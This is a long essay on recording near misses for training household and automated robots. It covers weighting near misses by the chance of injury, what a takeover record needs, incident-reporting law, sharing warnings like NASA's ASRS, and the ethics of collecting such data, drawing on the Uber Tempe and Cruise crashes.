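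A fleet therefore needs an easy way for customers and supervisors to report events, in addition to its automatic flags. Once a parent has reported the string, engineers can write a detector for it and search the old logs for other cases to learn how often it happens, which they couldn't tell from the parent's report alone.

### Do minor events predict major ones?

Chemical plants and refineries also investigate near misses, because a single accident there can kill many people. American process-safety rules require a company to start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic chemical release. Companies also count demands on their safety systems, such as when a pressure-relief valve opens, even if nothing harmful escapes.

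The theory behind much of this work comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the minor events would reduce the major ones in proportion.

Critics point out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records no longer exist. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is also evidence against relying on it. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But cuts and falls have little to do with an overfilled distillation tower. A more relevant warning was that flammable material had escaped eight times in earlier years from the vent stack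 that overflowed in 2005.

Some evidence supports Heinrich. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with a higher number of less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. This is compatible with Texas City if minor events predict major ones only when they share causes. Poor maintenance at a mine may cause both crushed fingers and deaths, but a refinery can prevent falls and still neglect its vent stack.

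For robot training, this means that a near miss should not have the same cost regardless of its type. If the log contains $n_i$ near misses of type $i$, and each had a chance $q_i$ of causing a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries is

$$H=\sum_i n_i\,q_i$$

A fixed ratio assumes that $q_i$ is the same for every type. Here is an invented log of 1,000 near misses where it isn't:

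| Near miss | Number | Chance of serious injury in each | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot brushes past an adult with a cold drink | 950 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.095 |
| Hot tea passes close to a toddler | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1.0 |

Training that halved the first type would reduce near misses by 47.5% but expected injuries by only 4%. Penalizing every near miss equally strongly favors this outcome because the first type is so common. The developer should instead set each penalty according to the probability and severity of harm.

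That chance is hard to estimate without waiting for injuries. One option is to rebuild the event in a simulator, as Li and colleagues did with driving logs, and vary when the child enters. If tea landed on the child in 8 of 100 variations, the estimate would be 8%, but its accuracy would depend on how realistically the simulator modeled the child and the tea.

The developer also needs to know what prevented the harm. Training should reinforce the braking if the robot braked in time, but penalize the approach if the child happened to turn away, even if the mug came equally close in both cases.

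### What a robot near-miss record needs

Gao and colleagues argue that a record of a takeover should preserve the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments, along with the trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. In their example, a robot misses a mug, an operator corrects it, and the robot finishes the task. The run succeeds but isn't autonomous, so the record must show that a person helped.

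Some research robots already record much of this information. *I3L* (2026) stores the action the policy proposed alongside the command the robot executed. It labels every frame as demonstration, human takeover, autonomous operation, or one of the 15 frames before a takeover. *OopsieRecover* (2026) also keeps a stretch of autonomous operation after the person hands back control, and asks the person to specify the type of correction.

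The robot's proposed action can easily go unrecorded. In Jiang and colleagues' method, a takeover that falls between two of the policy's scheduled plans adds nothing to the preference data, so a quick snatch of the mug could be missed. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could avoid this by storing the action it proposes at each decision.

Below is a sample record for the tea delivery, with times in seconds from the takeover:

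| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software and task | Policy version 3.2, carrying tea from the kitchen to the sofa |
| Autonomous segment | −20.0 to 0. The mug moves at 0.5 m/s. A child runs in at −1.6, 4.4 m from the mug. |
| Automatic trigger | −0.3. The gap is 1.15 m, below the stopping limit. |
| Human trigger | 0. The supervisor takes over at 40 cm and presses "danger to a person". |
| Proposed action | 0 to 2.0. Continue towards the sofa. |
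| Executed action | 0 to 2.0. Supervisor pulls the mug up and back. |
| Resumed segment | 2.0 to 14.0. The child has gone, and the policy finishes the delivery. |
| Task outcome | Tea delivered with human help |
| Safety outcome | Near miss. Closest distance 25 cm, no contact, a little tea on the floor. |
| What prevented harm | Probably the supervisor, though the child might have passed safely |
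| Record quality | Cameras and joint sensors working. Tea temperature not measured. |
| Reviewer's notes | The supervisor noticed the danger about 0.8 seconds before taking over. The mug was full to the brim. |

The robot can fill in the report's segments, actions and automatic trigger itself. The supervisor has to give her reason for taking over, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often do so simply because progress has stalled. A reviewer fills in the rest of the report.

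Each way of learning from takeovers uses a different part of the record. Copying requires the executed action, and preference training also requires the proposed action. A method that penalizes whatever led to the takeover requires the approach and the reason for the takeover. At ten frames a second, a 15-frame window would start 1.5 seconds before the takeover, just after the child appeared. A longer window would show how the robot reacted when she appeared, and the full run would also show the mug being filled.

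Gao and colleagues recommend separate labels for record quality, task outcome and who was in control. None of these shows whether anyone was in danger, so a safety record also needs the fourth outcome label in the table. Without it, this run would count only as an assisted success.

### What the law requires

Most existing laws require companies to report harm, not near misses, and several don't cover home robots at all.

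| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What companies must report | Would the sample near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | In force since 16 June 2025, for three years from April 2025 | Certain crashes of automated vehicles on public roads | No |
| California vehicle rules | In force since 28 April 2026 | Collisions, system failures and immobilized vehicles, plus braking events in testing | No |
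| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Machines that present a risk | Only if it revealed a dangerous fault |
| US workplace rules | In force | Deaths within 8 hours; hospital admissions, amputations and loss of an eye within 24 | No |
| US consumer product law | In force | Evidence of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Possibly |

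NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, companies must also report tow-aways within five days and many lesser crashes monthly. The fine can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The order covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it doesn't apply to household robots.

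NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 9,600 reports a year. Some commenters wanted the agency to add near misses and total mileage. The agency declined in May 2026, mainly because of the extra work for companies, but it plans to make the reporting order a permanent regulation. In July, the US transport secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

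California's new rules are the closest legal equivalent to flight data monitoring. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) instructs companies that test automated vehicles to submit monthly figures for braking events and miles driven, starting on 26 August 2026, which together give a rate. Vehicles in commercial service don't have to report braking events. The rules also allow police officers to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer must pass the notice on within 72 hours, so the state gets information that doesn't depend on the company's own detectors.

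The state also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which had included precautionary and routine takeovers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports didn't provide meaningful safety insights. This fits the Porsche study, in which most interventions were a matter of preference. Counting a robot fleet's takeovers without recording the reasons for them would probably reveal little about safety too.

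Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities promptly of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. Companies expected this duty to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

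Even then, Article 73 may not cover most robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moves machinery to the part of the AI Act for products regulated mainly under their own laws, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French workplace-accident organisation EUROGIP, says that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will come in a later act, so it is unclear whether robot makers will have an equivalent duty to report serious incidents.

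The Machinery Regulation does require some useful records. Software that performs a safety function must be able to log data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the purpose of these records is to show authorities that the machine complies with the law, and the requirement does not oblige manufacturers to share the data or learn from it.

Workplace rules protect employees, so they don't cover a family at home. They also make robot injuries hard to find. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) had to search death records by keyword and found 41 cases. Britain goes further than most countries by requiring employers to report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even if nobody is hurt.

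### Sharing warnings without sharing logs

There appears to be no shared database of robot incidents comparable to ASRS. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on news coverage, which rarely includes near misses or sensor data. RoboMIND, a public robot dataset, has 5,000 real-world failures labelled by cause, but they come from data collection rather than robots in service.

ASRS could be a model for such a database. NASA already runs a similar system with the railway regulator, and in 2021 it introduced an ASRS report form for drone operators. ASRS also shows that a useful warning can be short. Companies guard their failure data, but a competitor can learn from the tea-bag string without seeing the video or the robot's commands. One sentence saying that a child pulled the string and nearly tipped the mug is enough for another developer to add a string to its simulator. The original log would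 be more useful for training, but much of that added value depends on the two robots having similar bodies and sensors.

A shared system would need enough staff to read the reports. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that ASRS fully processed only 20% of its reports, and that funding had stayed flat. A single fleet could manage the workload. At one flagged clip per ten hours, as assumed earlier, 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would produce 800 clips a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 27 hours of work a day, or three to four full-time reviewers.

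### No rates, and a conflict over blame

Voluntary reports can't show whether robots are becoming safer. NASA received 90,100 aviation reports in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023, an 18% increase that could mean flying became more dangerous, there were more flights, or people became more willing to report. The reports also don't show what share of mistakes each group makes. Mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, but they may have made more than 3% of the mistakes. As with published accident videos, a developer would have to reweight shared reports before training on them. Automatic flags and operating hours from the logs could help with the reweighting for hazards that the software can detect.

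Protection from blame is harder to copy. The FAA has the power to suspend a pilot's licence, so it can promise not to. The supervisor of a home robot has no such licence, and the company probably worries most about lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive. ASRS doesn't solve this problem, because its protection excludes accidents and doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

A law could go further by keeping near-miss records out of court. Companies might then report more, but a family whose child was later scalded could lose the best evidence that the manufacturer knew about the danger. American courts already have a narrower rule that generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Under that rule, the family might be unable to use the robot's retraining after the scald as proof, but could still use an earlier near-miss record.

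One compromise would protect the supervisor's explanation and the reviewer's notes but leave the sensor log available to the family. The log would show how close the mug came, and people could still speak frankly about why. Without some protection for the explanation, the training labels may become less accurate, because a supervisor who knows that pressing "danger to a person" creates evidence against her employer may press "help with the task" instead.

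## The ethics of collecting near-miss data among bystanders and workers

Whether a developer was right to collect a near miss depends largely on whether the person in it would have been in danger anyway.

### Logging, early deployment and provocation

A developer can collect near-miss data among people in three ways. Logging means recording near misses in a service the developer would run anyway. Early deployment means putting robots among people before making the robots as safe as the developer could, partly to gather data. Provocation means creating the danger on purpose, for example by driving a robot at a child to see whether the robot stops.

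| Practice | Extra physical danger | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | None | Privacy protection, and quick action on any danger the log reveals |
| Early deployment | The gap between today's robot and a safer later one | Evidence that people are no worse off than without the robot, that safer methods can't supply the data, and a rule for when to stop |
| Provocation | All of it | Consent from everyone exposed, and a set-up in which a failure can't seriously hurt them |

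Tian and colleagues call for the "intentional collection" of dangerous robot data, which could mean any of these. Their request that companies keep the failure data they already have is the easiest to defend.

Logging can turn into early deployment. If a log shows that children pull the tea-bag string and the developer keeps serving tea to record more examples, the developer has chosen to expose those children to danger. Waymo faced a related choice over the school buses in Austin, when it refused the school district's request to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off. Waymo was presumably trying to run a taxi service rather than collect near misses. But it already knew about the danger, so continuing to operate needed a stronger justification than logging does.

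### People who never agreed

Researchers are normally expected to get informed consent, where participants learn the risks and then decide whether to take part. Parents who buy a tea-carrying robot can consent this way, but a neighbour's child who visits them can't, and neither can a pedestrian who steps in front of a test car.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, judge road testing by the principles of the Belmont Report, which underlies American rules on research with people. Respect for persons requires consent. Beneficence requires researchers to minimise harm and to proceed only if the benefits outweigh it. Justice requires sharing the benefits and harms fairly, but in road testing the public bears the risk and the companies gain most of the knowledge. The federal regulation based on these principles doesn't apply to most self-driving companies, because the government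 doesn't fund their tests, so Goedicke and colleagues use it only as an ethical standard.

Emergency medicine offers a possible substitute for individual consent. An unconscious patient can't agree to a trial, but an ethics board may approve one if the researchers consult the local community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. For test cars, approval by public authorities could serve a similar purpose if companies give the authorities enough data to understand what they are approving. Sharing data would also return some of the benefit to the people who bore the risk.

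Public consultation works better for streets than for homes. A city can hold a hearing about cars on its roads, but no public body decides which robots may carry tea in a private living room. A visiting child's parents could consent for her, but someone would have to remember to ask them.

Researchers sometimes skip consent when the risk is very small. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins that hidden people controlled in New York plazas. The team didn't ask passers-by for consent, and they avoided posters because these might deter some people and attract others. They justified relaxing the usual consent rules partly by the minimal risk to participants, a condition that a robot carrying hot tea near children doesn't meet.

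### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing.

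Uber's automated driving system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake instead, but gave her no alert when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

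The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Uber had removed some protections. In autumn 2017, it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It said a new tablet had made the job simple enough for one person. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because its radar might interfere with Volvo's.

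Uber already knew that people sometimes crossed away from crosswalks, so it is a weak defence here to say that only such testing can reveal unexpected hazards. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered it, but Uber hadn't built software to account for it.

The people of Tempe had little of the substitute consent that Goedicke and colleagues describe. Arizona didn't require an application for testing. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies that tested without anyone in the car, but allowed them to send it up to 60 days after testing began. Uber had an operator in the car, so it didn't have to send one.

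### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had the permits California required. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman (2024) reconstructs what followed in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software had misread the crash as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

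Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, despite warning signs such as repeated interference with emergency crews. A person in the car could have prevented the dragging and might have braked before the first impact.

Official approval can replace consent only if the officials know what happened. By the time Cruise was briefing regulators and the media, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes how the company left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Cruise gave the agency a full video the same day, but didn't correct the omission when it filed another report ten days after the crash. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company later admitted the federal charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

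Cruise also kept its other cars running after the crash, which its chief executive called an extremely rare event. Rarity is a weak reason to continue, since testing on public roads is partly meant to find rare events, and a company that finds one should check whether its other cars would do the same. ArcaMax reports that the woman had life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors.

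### The argument for releasing earlier

Waiting can also cost lives, because people keep driving while developers improve their software. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a way to estimate that cost. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
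|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than today's drivers | By 2035 | At release |
| Cover 80% of miles driven | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios. In the long term, according to RAND, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

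In simplified form, the number of lives saved in year $t$ is

$$L_t = H_t\,a_t\,s_t$$

where $H_t$ is the number of deaths if people did all the driving, $a_t$ is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and $s_t$ is the fraction by which they are safer. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that cover 5% of miles and are 10% safer save 185 lives. Cars that cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. The benefit therefore comes mostly in later decades.

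In this comparison, releasing cars early produces nearly perfect cars only about five years sooner. Most of the extra lives saved probably come from replacing human drivers earlier rather than from what the cars learn on the road. The scenarios therefore support using safe cars more strongly than they support collecting data on public roads.

The argument also assumes that $s_t$ is positive from the first day. If the cars are at first more dangerous than human drivers, more people die in the early years, and only later improvement can offset those deaths. The Tempe car had an operator because Uber expected its software to fail.

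It is also hard to tell whether a car is 10% safer. Issues in Science and Technology (2020) points out that there is no standard definition of safety for automated vehicles. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that the death rate is 10% lower would take over 40 billion miles of driving. A developer might sincerely believe that its cars were slightly safer when they were slightly more dangerous.

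Kalra accepts that a public backlash against a crash could halt the industry, and says the right release date is probably between the two extremes. Cruise's case supports her concern, although Koopman thinks the company's failure to disclose the dragging did more damage than the crash. RAND also stresses that the model works out the consequences of the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast cars will improve or how many people will buy them. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a self-driving company and states that he had no influence on the research.

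### Does the argument apply to homes and factories?

Suppose parents scald a child once in a million trips carrying hot tea, and a new robot does so once in 100,000. In 1,000 homes with ten trips a day, the robots would scald about 36 children in a year, compared with about four for parents. If the robots then became twice as safe as parents, preventing as many scalds as the first year added would take 18 years in the same 1,000 homes, or about two months in 100,000 homes.

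A company planning to sell many robots could therefore claim that early deployment reduces harm overall. But the children who benefited would not be the ones who got scalded. The company would also have to show that cold water, dummies and simulation couldn't have produced the same improvement. Parents can also let the robot carry everything except hot drinks until it improves, a safer option that has no equivalent in traffic.

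In a factory, a learning robot may replace heavy or dangerous manual work, so early use could prevent injuries. But the realistic alternative is often a conventional robot behind a fence. If that robot can do the job, comparing the learning robot with human labour overstates the benefit of early deployment.

### The people paid to watch

The operator in Tempe received much of the blame for a system that depended on her attention. The NTSB says its findings don't assign fault, but Arizona prosecutors later charged her and not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

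Her inattention was dangerous but predictable. The NTSB calls it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. A home-robot supervisor's job could be harder. If one dangerous moment occurred per 10,000 robot-hours, someone watching ten robots for eight hours a day would see one about every 125 working days. Expecting a supervisor to react within a second after months of uneventful video is unreasonable. A developer that relies on supervisors should test how often they catch staged dangers.

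After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, and put a second person back in each car. A camera now chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. The earlier cars also had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the video. Such monitoring can protect the public, but it also gives employers a detailed record of workers' behaviour. A fair policy would limit who sees the recordings and treat repeated lapses as evidence that the job needs redesigning.

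Remote staff may see the harm as it happens. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. According to one account of their view, "You could see and hear the bumps." Koopman found no indication that Cruise spoke to the contractors dealing with the car until weeks later. He is concerned about the lost safety information, but the contractors had also watched a woman suffer terrible injuries. Employers should interview remote staff promptly, offer them counselling, and let them stop work afterwards without losing pay. People who review accident clips for training need similar protection.

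Blame can also be misplaced in the other direction, as it was in Tesla's coded reports of crashes under remote control. Recording who was in control at each moment would protect workers from unfair blame.

Factory staff who work near a robot in training can consent more easily than pedestrians, but their consent may not be voluntary. A worker assigned to the robot by her manager may fear losing shifts if she refuses. An employer could ask for volunteers and offer other work at the same pay to anyone who declines. Video of the robot's near misses will also show how fast she works and when she rests, so managers who assess her shouldn't have access to it.

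### Strangers watching a home

When a remote supervisor helps a home robot, a stranger can see the family's living room. The owner may have accepted this, but a babysitter or a visiting child probably doesn't know. A light and a spoken notice could tell visitors when a person is watching, and a button could let them turn the camera off and stop the robot. Such notices may change how people behave around the robot, which is why the New York team avoided posters. In a home, the wish to record natural behavior isn't a good enough reason to hide the observer.

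The robot could store its video on board and send only the 20 seconds around a takeover or sudden stop. This would keep most of the family's day private but leave out earlier causes, such as an overfilled mug. Adding written notes of the robot's earlier actions would record some of those causes without sending more video.

### Hazards that simulation leaves to the public

Simulation endangers nobody while it produces data, but it can postpone the danger until the robot is on sale. If the designers leave the tea-bag string out of the simulation, a customer's child will be the first to test the robot's response to it. Like the pedestrian in Tempe, she will not have agreed to take part in a test.

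Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision. Engineers who thought the event that unlikely probably would not have simulated it. Goedicke and colleagues give a less serious example from Google's test cars, which encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair using a broom to chase a duck.

The harm from a missed hazard depends on how quickly the developer responds. If it occurs $r$ times per robot-hour, and $N$ robots each work $h$ hours a day, the expected number of further events in the $D$ days before a repair is

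$$E = r\,N\,h\,D$$

At the earlier rate of one string pull per 100,000 robot-hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would average 2.4 more string pulls if the repair took 30 days, and a fleet of 100,000 would average 240. If the developer stopped all tea deliveries within a day of the first report, the average for the smaller fleet would be at most 0.08. A trial with ten robots would be safer still, but it would take an average of 1,250 days to produce one string pull.

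A developer that trains robots in simulation should expand its fleet in stages and be able to suspend a task remotely. When it compares simulation with real-world training, it should also count injuries that occur after release. Otherwise simulation will look safer than it is, because the resulting injuries happen after the robots are sold rather than during training.

### Safeguards and the data they cost

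| Safeguard | Whom it protects | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dummies and staged tests | Everyone, if no person is in the robot's path | Natural reactions and unexpected hazards |
| Running a new policy without letting it act | Everyone near the robot, from that policy's mistakes | The consequences of the policy's own actions |
| Speed and force limits | Anyone the robot might touch | Evidence about faster or stronger movements |
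| Ethics review | People who can't consent | Time, and experiments the board rejects |
| Compensation | Injured people, but only afterwards | No data, though companies may have a reason to hide injuries |
| Public disclosure | People near other companies' robots | Some commercial advantage, and possibly candid reports |

Uber could have used staged tests and simulation to study a known hazard without endangering a pedestrian in Tempe. After the crash, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory braking system, which Uber had switched off in its own car, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed. Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original point of impact.

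Real people can take part in safety experiments if they know the plan. For *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), 32 adults gave informed consent and took turns as pedestrian and passenger in staged crosswalk encounters. The team recruited university staff, friends and relatives, so the data provide little evidence about how a surprised stranger would behave and none about children.

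A developer could test a new policy for carrying tea without letting it control the robot. An older, well-tested policy would carry the mug while the robot logged what the new one would have done. Reviewers could look for moments when the new policy would have failed to slow down near a child. But if it would have taken another route, reviewers couldn't tell from the log how the child would have reacted. The developer would have to simulate that part or test it with a dummy.

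Speed limits preserve more of the real interaction. Halving the mug's speed to 0.25 metres per second reduces the safe gap from about 1.2 metres to 0.8, by the earlier formula for stopping distance, if the robot brakes equally hard. But the tea would slosh differently at the higher speed, so the developer would still need cold-water tests before raising the limit. Uber gave up more data when it returned to public roads in December 2018, cutting its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph and using a one-mile loop instead of the 11.2-mile Tempe route. It reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped holding back emergency braking, but that result applies only to speeds up to 25 mph.

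Ethics review would be most useful before early deployment. A board that included parents, workers and outside safety engineers could ask why the company needs to collect data around real people, which people might get hurt, and what would make the company stop. Developers change their software too often for a full review of every version, so the board could approve limits on speed, fleet size and tasks, and require a new review before the company exceeds them.

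Compensation could discourage companies from deploying robots too early if families didn't have to prove negligence to receive it. At $100,000 per scald, a robot that scalds a child once in 100,000 trips would cost its maker $1 a trip, and one as safe as the parents would cost ten cents. An independent body should set the payment, because a company that set its own could keep it low and treat injuring children as a cheap way to get data.
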